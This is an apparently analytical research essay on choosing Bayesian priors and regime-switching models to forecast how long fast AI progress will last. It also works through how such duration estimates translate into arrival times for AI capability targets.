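A flat prior on p, which is Beta(1, 1), leads to Laplace's rule of succession. After n periods without an exit, the chance of an exit in the next period is 1/(n + 2). When this rule is applied to events in time, the answer depends on the length of a period. For the recent-speed-up history, the chance of ten more fast years is 0.27 with yearly periods and 0.22 with monthly ones. The results differ because a flat prior gives the regime an even chance of ending in its first period, whether that period is a month or a year. *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) removes this dependence. For an event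 that has never happened, its rule coincides with Gott's formula, and the chance of ten more fast years becomes 0.21.

An even chance of ending in the first period is usually too high anyway. *Limitations of Laplace’s rule of succession* argues that the rule therefore overestimates the chance of unprecedented events, and recommends choosing a lower starting probability from comparable cases or common sense. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains a framework of this kind, which Tom Davidson developed for forecasting artificial general intelligence. Davidson treated each calendar year as a trial with a constant but unknown chance of success. The same mathematics works for leaving a regime. Let f be the chance of an exit in the very first year and b the number of imaginary exits. After n years without an exit, the chance of one in the next year is

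1/(1/f + n/b)

With b = 1 and 14 years of data, lowering f from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the chance of ten more fast years from 0.60 to 0.70. With only 2.7 years of data, the same change raises it from 0.27 to 0.54.

Jeffreys' rule is another common default. It makes the prior proportional to the square root of the expected information in the data, so analysts get the same answer whether they work with exit rates or durations. For exits counted over T years in a regime, the expected information is T/λ, so the prior is proportional to λ^(−1/2), which is equivalent to having already seen half an exit in zero years.

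### Starting from a stated duration

Economists who have beliefs about how long regimes last usually build them directly into the prior. Sims and Zha used 531 months of US data to ask whether monetary policy had switched between regimes. Their prior for the monthly probability of staying in a regime peaked at 0.95, with a standard deviation of 0.025, to express a belief that regimes last about 20 months. With two regimes this would be roughly Beta(84, 5.4), for which the formula above gives an expected duration of 20 months. Their results barely changed when they used much vaguer priors.

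The same prior would dominate a short record. If a forecaster applied it to yearly AI data to express a belief that regimes last about 20 years, it would count as much as 89 years of observations with more than five exits. Fourteen real years without an exit would then raise the expected duration only from 20 to 23 years, and the chance of ten more fast years from 0.55 to 0.60.

A prior can also imply a different duration from the one the researcher intended. *Methods for Inference in Large Multiple-Equation Markov-Switching Models* (Sims, Waggoner and Zha, 2006) used a prior with an average staying probability of 0.85, intended to give an average stay of six to seven quarters. But its four-regime models allowed moves only between neighbouring regimes. With some exits removed, the same settings implied an average staying probability of 0.94, or about 17 quarters. The paper notes this problem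 and recommends setting the prior directly on the probabilities that remain free after the restriction, to preserve the intended duration.

Both of those figures come from putting the average p into 1/(1 − p), which does not give the average duration. The unrestricted prior for each regime's staying probability is Beta(17, 3), which implies an average duration of 9.5 quarters. The restricted prior is Beta(17, 1), which implies an infinite average duration. Sims and colleagues chose a prior of this form so that the estimate of p could reach 1 if the data supported a permanent regime.

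Users of Dynare, a software package for macroeconomic models, enter the average duration of each regime, and the software builds the transition matrix from those durations. Users could once enter infinity, but the developers later removed that option and required a permanent regime to be stated as an explicit restriction on the transition matrix. That seems right, because assuming that a regime can never end makes it a different model, and readers should be able to see that assumption.

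### Priors on the spell lengths themselves

With a Beta prior on p, spell lengths still follow a geometric distribution, in which one period is always the most likely length. Koop and Potter (2004), in *Forecasting and Estimating Multiple Change-Point Models*, objected to this and put the prior on the spell lengths instead. In their model, the length of a spell minus one period follows a Poisson distribution whose mean has a gamma prior, so the most likely length can be, for example, ten or thirty periods. The chance of leaving a regime also changes with its age, unlike in the standard model. An unfinished spell contributes to the likelihood the probability of lasting at least as long as it has, and further breaks can occur after the data end.

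Koop and Potter's application shows how much the choice of prior can matter. They fitted their model to US output growth from 1947 to 2004, with settings that imply an average spell of about 14 quarters, and estimated about 40 volatility regimes in those 57 years. Kim, Nelson and Piger had described nearly the same period with a single break in 1984. Koop and Potter took their result as evidence that volatility had changed gradually, which may be correct. But they wrote that a more substantive study would test how sensitive the results were to the prior, and without that test it is hard to say how many of the 40 regimes came from the data.

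Another approach is to estimate the prior from earlier regimes. Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2006), in *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks*, assume that each regime's parameters come from a common distribution, which they estimate from past breaks and average over when forecasting. This is more flexible than assuming that every regime has the same exit rate. If past regimes lasted very different lengths of time, the common distribution will be wide and the forecast for the present regime will be uncertain.

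Koop and Potter think that a common distribution suits comparisons between groups better than it suits a time series, where the latest regimes should count most. They object to it for the growth and volatility parameters, but use one for durations. Their objection still has some force for AI durations, because a boom in the 1960s and one in the 2010s have little in common. A bigger problem is that AI has at most two completed fast spells, which are too few to estimate the spread of a distribution well. The analyst would therefore need a prior for the common distribution as well, and that prior would largely determine the result.

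### Borrowing from other technologies

If AI's own history contains too few exits, US labour productivity is a reasonable place to look for others. In Kahn and Rich's model, growth was high until 1973 and again from 1997 to 2005, which gives two fast spells of about 25 and 8 years. The first spell was already running when the data began, but with a constant exit rate only the observed years count. Two exits in 33 years of fast growth give a gamma prior with A₀ = 2 and B₀ = 33.

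On its own, this prior gives a fast regime a (33/43)² = 0.59 chance of lasting ten years. But "two exits in 33 years" is itself data, so this prior depends on an earlier one. Setting A₀ = 2 assumes that the earlier prior was proportional to 1/λ. Jeffreys' prior would make A₀ 2.5, and a flat prior would make it 3. For the single-era history, the chance of ten more fast years would then be 0.68 with A₀ = 2, 0.62 with 2.5 and 0.56 with 3.

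Semiconductors are closer to AI. Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel (2008), in *Shifting Trends in Semiconductor Prices and the Pace of Technological Progress*, studied a period from about 1995 to 2001 when quality-adjusted chip prices fell unusually fast. Prices then fell more slowly. Adding this period to the productivity prior as one exit in six years would lower the single-era figure from 0.68 to 0.60, but there are two reasons not to add it. Changes in chipmakers' profit margins explain part of the swing in prices, so the fast decline was not purely technological. Cheap chips also helped cause the productivity boom of 1997 to 2005, so the two endings are hardly independent.

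Cross-country data contain far more exits from fast growth. Jerzmanowski (2006), in *Empirics of Hills, Plateaus, Mountains and Plains*, fitted a Markov-switching model to growth in many countries at once, with four regimes ranging from crisis to "miracle growth". Pooling countries makes the transition probabilities much easier to estimate, but those probabilities differ between countries. Countries with weak institutions also entered fast growth but were worse at sustaining it. A forecaster who borrows an average exit rate from such a sample still has to decide which countries AI resembles, and nobody has a good way to do that.

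Productivity growth is also an imperfect comparison, because it covers the whole economy and depends on how quickly businesses adopt technology as well as how quickly the technology improves. One way to allow for this is to count each borrowed exit and year as half, which gives A₀ = 1 and B₀ = 16.5. This raises the single-era figure from 0.68 to 0.75. The prior's average exit rate stays the same, but the prior is wider, and the extra weight on very low rates raises the chance of survival more than the extra weight on very high rates lowers it.

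### How much the choice of prior matters

The table gives the chance of ten more fast years for each history of AI progress under three of these priors.

| Prior | Imaginary data | Single-era | Recurring-boom | Recent-speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jeffreys | Half an exit in 0 years | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Flat on λ | 1 exit in 0 years | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Productivity-based | 2 exits in 33 years | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.61 |

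For example, the flat prior and the recurring-boom history give A = 1 + 2 = 3 and B = 39, so the chance is (39/49)³ = 0.50.

The choice of prior moves the figure by 9 percentage points for the recurring-boom history, 18 for the single-era history and 40 for the recent-speed-up history, as expected from the number of exits and the length of each record. The median remaining time varies more, from 10 to 14 years for the recurring-boom history, 14 to 42 for the single-era history and 2.7 to 15 for the recent-speed-up history.

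The stability of the recurring-boom column is a little misleading. Its history is the single-era history plus two completed booms that lasted 25 years in total. Using it in effect gives the present era a prior that includes two exits in 25 years, and that prior comes from AI winters that do not appear in the compute series. Much of the difference between the columns is therefore also a difference in priors.

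For the recent-speed-up history, the choice of which exits and months to count matters as much as the prior. If Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 ended one fast regime and began another with the same exit rate, the three figures in that column fall to 0.10, 0.05 and 0.48. If there was no exit, but the first 18 months are left out because nobody would have noticed a shorter regime, the flat prior gives 0.11 and the productivity-based prior gives 0.60. The productivity-based figures change less because 33 of the years they are based on have nothing to do with AI.

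None of these priors allows for a regime that never ends. A gamma distribution gives a probability of zero to λ being exactly 0, and a Beta distribution does the same for p = 1. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane dealt with this problem in 1932 by setting aside some probability for a rule without exceptions. Suppose that a forecaster gives a 10% prior probability to a permanent fast regime and otherwise uses the productivity-based prior. Under that prior, the chance of the 14 years already seen is (33/47)² = 0.49, while a permanent regime was certain to last that long. The probability of permanence rises to

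0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.49) = 0.18

Allowing for the possibility that fast progress is permanent raises the chance of ten more fast years only from 0.68 to 0.74. It raises the chance of a hundred more from 0.10 to 0.27, and almost all of that increase comes from the forecaster's 10% prior on permanence. A forecaster can therefore mostly ignore the question of permanence when forecasting the next decade, but not the next century.

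### Setting the prior beside the posterior

A published estimate should give the same quantities before and after the data, in units that a reader can judge. Exits and years work well. For the productivity-based prior, the comparison looks like this:

| | Prior alone | Single-era | Recurring-boom | Recent-speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exits, with the prior's share | 2 | 2 (all) | 4 (half) | 2 (all) |
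| Years, with the prior's share | 33 | 47 (70%) | 72 (46%) | 35.7 (92%) |
| Chance of ten more fast years | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| 90% range for the expected duration (years) | 7–93 | 10–132 | 9–53 | 8–100 |

The estimate of 0.61 for the recent speed-up comes almost entirely from the prior, so it mainly reflects US productivity since the 1940s. A reader who saw only that number might mistake it for a finding about AI.

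The recurring-boom column shows why the table should include the range. Its value of 0.59 matches the prior, but the data cut the top of the range from 93 years to 53 because the two AI booms ended at about the same rate as the productivity spells. A posterior value can match the prior because the data were uninformative or because they agreed with it, and readers can distinguish these cases only by checking whether the range narrowed.

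The flat and Jeffreys priors have no "before" column because they contain no years and their total probability is infinite, so they imply no forecast until some data arrive. (For the same reason, they are unsafe in a model with hidden regimes, where a simulated history may leave a regime with no data.) Their forecasts after a single year of data show what they assume. A forecaster in 2013, one year into the deep learning era, would have given it a 9% chance of lasting another ten years under the flat prior, 30% under Jeffreys' prior and 60% under the productivity-based prior. The era did last, but a single case can't decide between the priors. Still, someone who would have found 9% absurd in 2013 has a reason to distrust the flat prior's 21% for the speed-up that began in 2024.

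## When the chance of leaving the regime is not constant

All the priors so far describe a single exit rate that stays constant throughout the regime. There is good reason to doubt this for AI, because a boom may become more or less likely to end as it ages, may depend on money and electricity that will eventually run short, and may end because progress speeds up again. Economists have built all of these possibilities into Markov-switching models, but the extra parameters are hard to estimate for AI because the record of its progress contains at most two exits.

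### Exit rates that change with age

A regime has duration dependence if its chance of ending depends on how long it has lasted. Durland and McCurdy (1993), in *Duration Dependent Transitions in a Markov Model of U.S. GNP Growth*, added this to Hamilton's model. The usual formula for the staying probability is a logistic curve, which keeps it between 0 and 1:

p(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−(β₀ + β₁a)))

Here *a* is the regime's age in periods. As the regime ages, it becomes less likely to end if β₁ is positive and more likely if β₁ is negative. If β₁ is zero, the staying probability is constant.

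A semi-Markov model takes a more direct route. The analyst chooses a distribution for the length of a spell, and the transition table is used only to decide which regime comes next. A common choice is the Weibull distribution, in which a spell outlasts t years with probability

S(t) = e^(−(t/c)^k)

The exit rate at age t is (k/c) × (t/c)^(k−1). The scale c stretches or shrinks all spells by the same factor, and the shape k determines whether the exit rate falls with age (k below 1), stays constant (k equal to 1), or rises (k above 1).

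The next table applies this to the deep learning era, now 14 years old. Every row uses the expected duration of 19.5 years estimated from the recurring-boom history.

| Shape k | Exit rate at 1 year | At 14 years | At 24 years | Chance of reaching 14 years | Chance of ten more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.160 | 0.043 | 0.033 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.051 | 0.051 | 0.051 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
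| 2 | 0.004 | 0.058 | 0.099 | 0.67 | 0.46 |

The three shapes give nearly the same chance of an exit this year but different chances over the next decade, which is the period a forecaster wants to know about.

In AI, the exit rate could plausibly rise or fall as a period of fast progress goes on. It might rise because developers use up the easy improvements first, and because spending can't keep multiplying every year forever. It might fall because a boom is most vulnerable before the industry has paying customers, and an industry that has survived its early years has data centres, staff and revenue to carry it through a bad year.

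### What business cycles show about age

Durland and McCurdy found strong duration dependence in US recessions and none in expansions. Lam repeated the test on a longer, revised series, and the effect in recessions was no longer statistically significant. The revisions lowered the estimated chance of a recession continuing for another quarter from 0.76 to 0.21, so recessions would rarely last long enough for their age to have much effect.

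When Lam also let average growth change with a regime's age, duration dependence reappeared, mostly in expansions. In one version, the probability that an expansion would continue for another quarter was barely 0.80 at the start, 0.90 after 10 quarters and 0.95 after 20. Hamilton's model has 9 parameters, Durland and McCurdy's has 11, and Lam's fullest version has 15. The extra parameters improved the fit by far more than chance would explain, but Lam could estimate them from 179 quarters of data that included several completed spells of each regime.

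Other methods give different results. Rudebusch (2016), in *Will the Economic Recovery Die of Old Age?*, fitted a Weibull distribution to the lengths of postwar expansions and found that the exit rate barely changed as an expansion aged. An expansion that had lasted 50 months had about a 23% chance of ending within the next year, and older ones had about the same chance. *Duration Dependence in US Expansions* uses more flexible methods and reports the opposite of Lam's result. The chance of a recession within a year rises from about 10% after five quarters of expansion to between 30% and 40% after more than 35 quarters.

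Economists have studied roughly the same dozen expansions and reached different conclusions about whether an expansion becomes more likely to end as it ages, less likely, or neither. It seems unlikely that anyone could get a clearer answer from three AI booms.

Rudebusch also found that the shape can differ between historical periods. Between 1854 and 1938, US expansions did become more likely to end as they aged. Rudebusch attributes the difference mainly to a large federal government that began trying to stabilise the economy after the Second World War. If so, the shape depends on institutions, and the AI booms of the 1960s and 1980s may be little help in predicting how the present boom's chance of ending will change as it ages.

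### Why one unfinished spell cannot reveal the shape

A spell that is still running after 14 years contributes only S(14) to the likelihood. Every row of the table has an expected duration of 19.5 years, which makes S(14) 0.67 for a shape of 2 and 0.30 for a shape of 0.5. The likelihood is therefore a little over twice as high with the rising exit rate, but only because the expected duration is fixed. If it is 1,000 years instead, S(14) is 0.85, 0.99 and above 0.999 for shapes of 0.5, 1 and 2, and all three values approach 1 as the duration grows. Any shape can therefore fit an unfinished spell as well as any other if the scale is long enough.

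Completed spells carry some information about shape. In the recurring-boom history, with spells of 18 and 7 years and one unfinished at 14, the best-fitting shape is about 2.8. It fits only 2.7 times as well as a constant exit rate, a difference chance could easily produce. But using this shape instead of a constant rate lowers the chance of ten more fast years from 0.60 to 0.11. The data barely constrain the shape parameter, yet adding it changes the forecast more than any choice of prior did for that history.

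Pooling different kinds of booms can also make the exit rate appear to fall with age when each boom's rate is constant. Suppose some booms rest on durable technology and have a low exit rate, while others rest on a fad and have a high one. The fads tend to end first, so the booms that reach their tenth year are mostly the durable ones, and the pooled exit rate falls with age.

Uncertainty about a constant exit rate has a similar effect, because low rates become more plausible the longer the regime survives. With the gamma posterior from the previous section, the expected exit rate s years from now, if the regime is still running, is A/(B + s). For the single-era history with the productivity-based prior, this rate falls from 2/47 (0.043) today to 2/57 (0.035) in ten years. A forecaster who also assumes that the exit rate itself falls as the regime ages should have a separate reason for doing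 so, to avoid counting the same survival twice.

### Exit rates that depend on measured conditions

A regime's age may matter less than its circumstances. Filardo (1994), in *Business-Cycle Phases and Their Transitional Dynamics*, let the transition probabilities of a Hamilton model vary with economic indicators. The formula is the same logistic curve with an indicator z in place of age:

p(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−(c₀ + c₁z)))

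Filardo and Gordon later used a probit curve, which has a very similar shape, as Li and Liu note. (Anyone who wants to copy the original should be careful. Estima, which sells econometrics software, warns that Filardo's 1994 results contain clear errors and that the data provided do not reproduce them.)

The expected duration is no longer 1/(1 − p), because p changes from one period to the next. If the staying probabilities over the coming periods are p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, the expected duration of a new spell is

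1 + p₁ + p₁p₂ + p₁p₂p₃ + …

The forecaster therefore has to predict the indicator before predicting the regime.

The obvious indicators for AI are spending, electric power, and the supply of chips and training data. Developers' revenue is also a good candidate because it pays for the computers. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in early 2026. But total growth sped up partly because Anthropic, which was growing about tenfold a year, had become a larger share of the total, while OpenAI was growing three- to fourfold.

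A deeper problem with using spending as an indicator is that investors spend more on AI because it is progressing quickly. *Choosing Information Variables for Transition Probabilities* (Filardo, 1998) shows that the usual estimation method is valid if the indicator is uncorrelated with the hidden regime, given the observed series. Otherwise the analyst has to model the indicator and the series jointly. Researchers often try to avoid this by using last period's indicator, but Filardo warns that this fails when the observed series responds to the regime with a delay. AI benchmarks probably do respond with a delay, because a laboratory knows how good its next model is months before outsiders can test it, and it can order more chips in the meantime.

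### When compute growth might slow

In a 2025 discussion, Sevilla and Edelman of Epoch AI thought developers could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for a couple of years by using whole data centres for single training runs, but expected growth to then fall to between 2.5-fold and threefold a year. Part of the fivefold growth had come from longer training runs, which have a natural limit. Chips and algorithms keep improving, so a developer who waits to start can finish the same run sooner, and developers don't want to spend a year training a model while competitors release theirs. Three to six months seemed a reasonable length.

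They still expected the largest run of 2030 to use about 10^29 operations, a thousand times as many as the runs of 2025. That is fourfold growth a year, which fits their other forecast only if the slowdown comes late or is mild at first.

A model with only a slow and a fast regime cannot represent a slowdown to moderate growth of 2.5-fold to threefold a year. Compute grew about 1.5-fold a year before 2010 and about fourfold a year after it, and the midpoint between these rates on a logarithmic scale is about 2.5-fold. A Hamilton filter with only those two regimes would give them about equal probability at 2.5-fold growth, and would still give the fast regime a higher probability at threefold. The sensible reading would be that growth had entered a third, moderate regime.

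A limit that people can see coming also has a different effect from a constant risk. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the exit rate is 0.05 a year until the end of 2030, while developers can still find the money and power, and 0.25 a year afterwards. The chance of ten more fast years from December 2026 is then

e^(−(4 × 0.05 + 6 × 0.25)) = 0.18

compared with 0.61 if the rate stayed at 0.05. The expected remaining time is 6.9 years instead of 20. Nothing in the first 14 years of the regime could have revealed this. The second rate comes entirely from reasoning about spending and power.

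### Reinforcement learning as a one-time gain

Some forecasters argued in 2025 that the speed-up in METR's time horizons would be temporary. Developers had been rapidly increasing the compute they used for reinforcement learning, but from a low base. Once it matched the compute used for pretraining, both could grow only as fast as total compute, which was growing more slowly. Time horizons would then return to their old growth rate, less than a year ahead of the old trend. In a switching model, the exit rate would rise as reinforcement learning compute caught up, and it would soon be very high.

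Progress had not returned to the old trend by December 2026. ECI was still rising at about its post-2024 pace, and METR had raised its estimates of how fast time horizons were growing. This counts against the forecast, but less clearly against the reasoning behind it. The gain from reinforcement learning could have ended at one company while another was still catching up, which is close to nostalgebraist's explanation of Anthropic's late acceleration. Better pretraining or AI assistance could also have replaced reinforcement learning as the source of growth. A regime can outlast its original cause, so a forecast based on a correct explanation of why progress sped up may still get the date of the slowdown wrong.

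### The statistical price of adding indicators

In *Frequentist forecasting in regime-switching models with extended Hamilton filter*, Okuyama, Schaffland and colleagues (2025) show how hard it is to estimate what drives a transition. They followed 119 mathematics students at a German university over 50 time points and modelled the shift from not intending to drop out to intending to. The chance of the shift depended on students' mathematical skills, seven measures of mood and motivation, and three interactions between skills and those measures.

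The model's intercept was 1.53, with a standard error of 0.63, but all eleven slopes had standard errors larger than their estimates. Five runs from different starting points fitted the data almost equally well, yet their slopes differed by about as much as the slopes' own size. The runs agreed much more closely on the regimes, with any two matching on at least 113 of the 119 students. It is therefore possible to identify the current regime fairly well and still learn almost nothing about what causes it to change.

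Missing answers made the problem worse in that study, and the seven measures probably overlap. Still, it had separate histories for 119 students, 45 of whom dropped out, whereas AI has only one history.

With no exits, the data cannot determine the slope c₁, because any slope fits equally well if c₀ is large enough. With two exits, an irrelevant indicator can easily seem to predict them. If we rank the 39 fast years of the recurring-boom history by an indicator unrelated to AI, the chance that both exits fall among its ten worst years is (10/39) × (9/38), or 6%. An analyst who tries 16 such indicators should expect about one to look like a good predictor of AI winters.

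Some models combine several of these ideas. *Business cycle dynamics with duration dependence and leading indicators* (2007) uses both the regime's age and leading indicators, and takes the regimes from the NBER's dates instead of inferring them. Ntantamis (2010), in *A Duration Hidden Markov Model for the Identification of Regimes*, makes the logarithm of a spell's length depend on outside variables, and finds that bull markets are shorter when short-term interest rates are high. But in that model, the distribution of a spell's length depends only on conditions at its start. This would be a strange assumption for AI, because the length of the present era would then depend on conditions in 2012 and not on any later shortage of chips or power.

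For AI, it seems better to set an indicator's effect by judgement, as in the 2030 example, and to show the forecast with and without that effect, as one would with a prior.

### Regimes that end by speeding up

So far "exit" has mostly meant a slowdown, but the one shift that nearly everyone accepts in each AI series was a speed-up. A model with slow, fast and faster regimes can treat the two directions separately. Its transition table is:

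| Regime this period | Slow next period | Fast next period | Faster next period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow | 1 − a − b | a | b |
| Fast | c | 1 − c − d | d |
| Faster | e | f | 1 − e − f |

A three-regime model has six free transition probabilities, compared with two in the two-regime model, and a third growth rate. The extra regime can help with US output. Boldin found that a simple three-regime model was more robust than Hamilton's, especially if each regime had to last more than one quarter. But the US economy has moved between its regimes many times, while the AI data since 2021 contain at most two shifts, one from slow to fast and one from fast to faster. Maximum likelihood would set the probabilities of the other four kinds of shift to zero because they have never happened, and the fitted model would then imply that AI progress can only speed up.

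In continuous time, the fast regime's exit rate λ splits into an upward part, λ(up), and a downward part, λ(down). When the regime ends, the chance that it ends upward is λ(up)/λ. With u upward and d downward exits in T years, the likelihood is

λ(up)^u × λ(down)^d × e^(−(λ(up) + λ(down))T)

and the best estimates are u/T and d/T. An upward exit shortens the estimated duration of the regime but does not raise the estimated rate of slowdowns.

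Whether a speed-up should count as an exit therefore depends on the question. Someone who wants to extend the current ECI trend of about 15 points a year needs the full exit rate, because a speed-up would break the trend just as a slowdown would. Someone who wants to know when AI progress will slow down needs the downward rate and assumptions about what happens after a speed-up. If the upward and downward rates are both 0.1 a year, the fast regime has an expected duration of five years, as in the first section's example. But if a faster regime would last five years on average and then give way to a slow one, the expected time until slow progress is 5 + 0.5 × 5, or 7.5 years.

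### Whether AI research can keep accelerating itself

The main reason to expect exits to a faster regime is that AI now helps build better AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) infers how much AI must be helping from METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed.

Progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better algorithms. If compute growth hasn't sped up, algorithms must be improving more than twice as fast as before, perhaps two to three times as fast, allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up and its causes. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour has increased, labour must have risen by the square of the algorithmic speed-up, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises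 Cotra's guess to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally reported a figure of about 12.

Cotra then argues that this could compound. Better AI gives researchers more help, so they produce better AI sooner, and a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. On this view, the upward exit rate rises with every improvement, and soon no stable regimes would remain to estimate.

A small model, again only an illustration, shows what the disagreement turns on. Let A be the quality of a laboratory's algorithms, L its research labour, including AI, and C its computing power for experiments. The growth rate of A is

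g = θ × L^0.5 × C^0.5 × A^(−β)

where θ is a constant and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If L rises tenfold once and then stays put, g rises about 3.2-fold and then drifts back down as A grows. Keeping up a faster pace takes labour or compute that grows faster, which is why Cotra's estimate goes up over time.

Now suppose that better algorithms themselves add labour, so that L is proportional to A^ε. The growth rate becomes proportional to

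C^0.5 × A^(0.5ε − β)

With compute held fixed, progress accelerates if ε is greater than 2β and fades if it is smaller. So the same feedback can lead to an upward or a downward exit, depending on ε and β, which nobody has measured well.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, goes through the loop step by step. Progress seems to have doubled through added labour without running into a shortage of compute, which is evidence against compute already being a tight bottleneck. But Davidson always thought a later bottleneck more plausible, and the new evidence doesn't rule that out. Some algorithms may also work only at larger scales of training, in which case progress would slow if training runs stopped growing. Davidson updated strongly towards AI soon automating AI research, but only moderately towards an explosion of progress after that.

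Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, questions whether labour contributes so much. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. In Tadepalli's model, progress is proportional to L^0.55 × C^0.45, so doubling the pace through labour alone would take about 3.5 times as much labour, while doubling both inputs would also achieve it. Allowing for the extra compute lowers AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration from METR's estimate of 80% to under 50%. If this is right, the loop depends on a supply of chips and power that AI researchers can't speed up at will, and the limits on spending also matter for upward exits.

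The agreement between Cotra's tenfold estimate and the staff's twelvefold one is also weaker support than it looks. In spring 2026 Anthropic's staff put their gain at about fourfold. Todd thought this was too high, citing a METR study in which software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. He preferred an outside estimate of 1.6-fold, which would speed up progress by a factor of only about 1.2. The later reports may be similarly overstated.

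Mowshowitz (2026), however, stresses in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's staff saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. METR's staff had access to data that none of these critics has seen. But METR also says that much of that evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers are unsure how to put it together. It seems reasonable to give the upward exit rate a substantial value for the next few years and to treat the forecast of superintelligence within a year as one end of a wide range.

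### If the regime of 2024 has already ended

If Anthropic's speed-up was a real shift for AI as a whole, the regime that began in April 2024 gave way to a faster one in October 2025. The fast and faster regimes can then either share one exit rate, as in the earlier calculations, or have separate rates. The table shows the results for both options, with chances calculated using the productivity-based prior of two exits in 33 years.

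| Reading of late 2025 | Estimated expected duration | Chance that the present regime lasts ten more years | Chance of no slowdown within ten years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No shift | Infinite (no exit in 2.7 years) | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Upward exit, shared exit rate | 2.7 years | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Upward exit, separate exit rates | 1.5 years for the 2024 regime; infinite for the new one | 0.60 | 0.61 |

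The estimate for the 2024 regime falls from infinity to 1.5 years, with an approximate 95% interval of 4 months to 26 years. If the new regime has its own exit rate, 14 months without an exit imply an expected duration of at least about five months.

The last column assumes that the fast and faster regimes are equally likely to slow down. It is the same for every reading because each contains 2.7 years without a slowdown. Both exits in the productivity-based prior, in 1973 and 2005, were also slowdowns, as were the two AI winters. These comparisons are therefore better for estimating the downward rate than the full exit rate, and they contain no evidence about how often a fast regime gives way to a faster one.

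The sequence of regimes is a weak source of that evidence. Slow growth in compute lasted about 56 years, from 1956 to 2012. The next shift came 12 years later, in ECI, and the one after that came 18 months later, in Anthropic's version of the index. If each regime were shorter than the last by a similar factor, the present one should have lasted two to four months, but it has already lasted 14. Adding the February 2026 break in OpenAI's pretraining loss, about four months after Anthropic's speed-up, would make the pattern fit, but the sequence would then combine four different series.

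## Turning a regime's duration into a forecast of when AI reaches a given level

Most people who ask how long fast progress will last want to know when AI will reach some level of ability. That date depends on how far away the level is, how fast AI improves in each regime, and how soon the fast regime ends.

### The arrival-time formula

Suppose AI has to gain G points to reach a target. It gains f points a year in the fast regime and s points a year afterwards, and the fast regime has τ years left. If τ is at least G/f, AI reaches the target within the fast regime, after G/f years. Otherwise it has gained fτ points when the regime ends, and the other G − fτ points take (G − fτ)/s years. Adding the two stretches and rearranging gives a formula that covers both cases:

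arrival time = G/s − (f/s − 1) × min(τ, G/f)

The first term is the wait if the fast regime ended today. Each further year of fast progress shortens that wait by f/s − 1 years, until AI reaches the target.

If the exit rate λ is known, the chance of arriving before the regime ends is e^(−λG/f). The average of min(τ, G/f) is the area under the survival curve e^(−λt) between 0 and G/f, so

mean arrival time = G/s − (f/s − 1) × (1 − e^(−λG/f))/λ

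### A target 60 points away

This example assumes a gap of 60 points on the ECI and speeds of 15 and 8 points a year. The gap is hypothetical, because nobody knows which score corresponds to any particular milestone. For scale, Epoch AI scores GPT-4 (March 2023) at 126 and Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) at 162, a difference of 36 points.

AI gains 60 points in 4 years if the fast regime lasts that long, and in 7.5 years if it ends immediately. With the exit rate of 0.051 a year from the recurring-boom history, there is an 82% chance that AI gains all 60 points before the fast regime ends, and the mean time to gain them is about 4.3 years.

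That mean isn't a typical outcome, because the wait is exactly 4 years in 82% of cases and between 4 and 7.5 years in the rest. *METR Time Horizons* reports that some people inside AI laboratories have described similar timelines, in which either AI reaches human level while companies are still rapidly buying more chips, or the buying slows and the remaining improvements take many more years.

λ is unknown. Under the flat prior, the chance that a regime now T years old lasts long enough to reach the target is T/(T + G/f). This chance is 14/18, or 0.78, for the single-era history and 2.7/6.7, or 0.40, for the recent-speed-up history. The next table adds the productivity-based prior and a target four times as far away.

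| Basis for the exit rate | 60 points: chance of arriving in the fast regime | 60 points: mean wait (years) | 240 points: chance of arriving in the fast regime | 240 points: mean wait (years) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known, 0.051 a year | 0.82 | 4.3 | 0.44 | 20.4 |
| Flat prior, single-era | 0.78 | 4.4 | 0.47 | 20.7 |
| Flat prior, recent-speed-up | 0.40 | 5.4 | 0.14 | 25.4 |
| Productivity-based prior, single-era | 0.85 | 4.3 | 0.56 | 19.6 |
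| Productivity-based prior, recent-speed-up | 0.81 | 4.4 | 0.48 | 20.3 |

The flat prior gives an infinite expected duration for both histories, but all the mean waits are finite. Even if the fast regime never ended, reaching the target would take G/f years, so the extremely long durations that make the expected duration infinite don't make the mean wait infinite.

### Why duration matters more for distant targets

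Across the table, the mean wait varies by only about a year for 60 points but by almost six years for 240 points. AI would need 30 years to cover 240 points at the slow pace. Even unbroken fast progress would take 16 years, which is longer than the deep learning era has lasted so far.

If G/f is short compared with the regime's expected duration, the mean is approximately

G/f + (f/s − 1) × λ × (G/f)²/2

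The second term is the expected delay from a possible slowdown, and it grows with the square of the distance to the target. A more distant target takes longer to reach, so the fast regime is more likely to end first, and an early end leaves more points to gain at the slower rate. With λ at 0.051, the expected delay is four months for a target 60 points away and about 4.4 years for one 240 points away.

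A constant exit rate is also harder to believe over 16 years than over four. Epoch AI estimates that developers wait almost no time to rent chips, but two to three years for a very large data centre with its own power plant, and four to five years for a new cutting-edge chip factory. A 16-year fast regime is plausible only if compute keeps growing through those longer waits.

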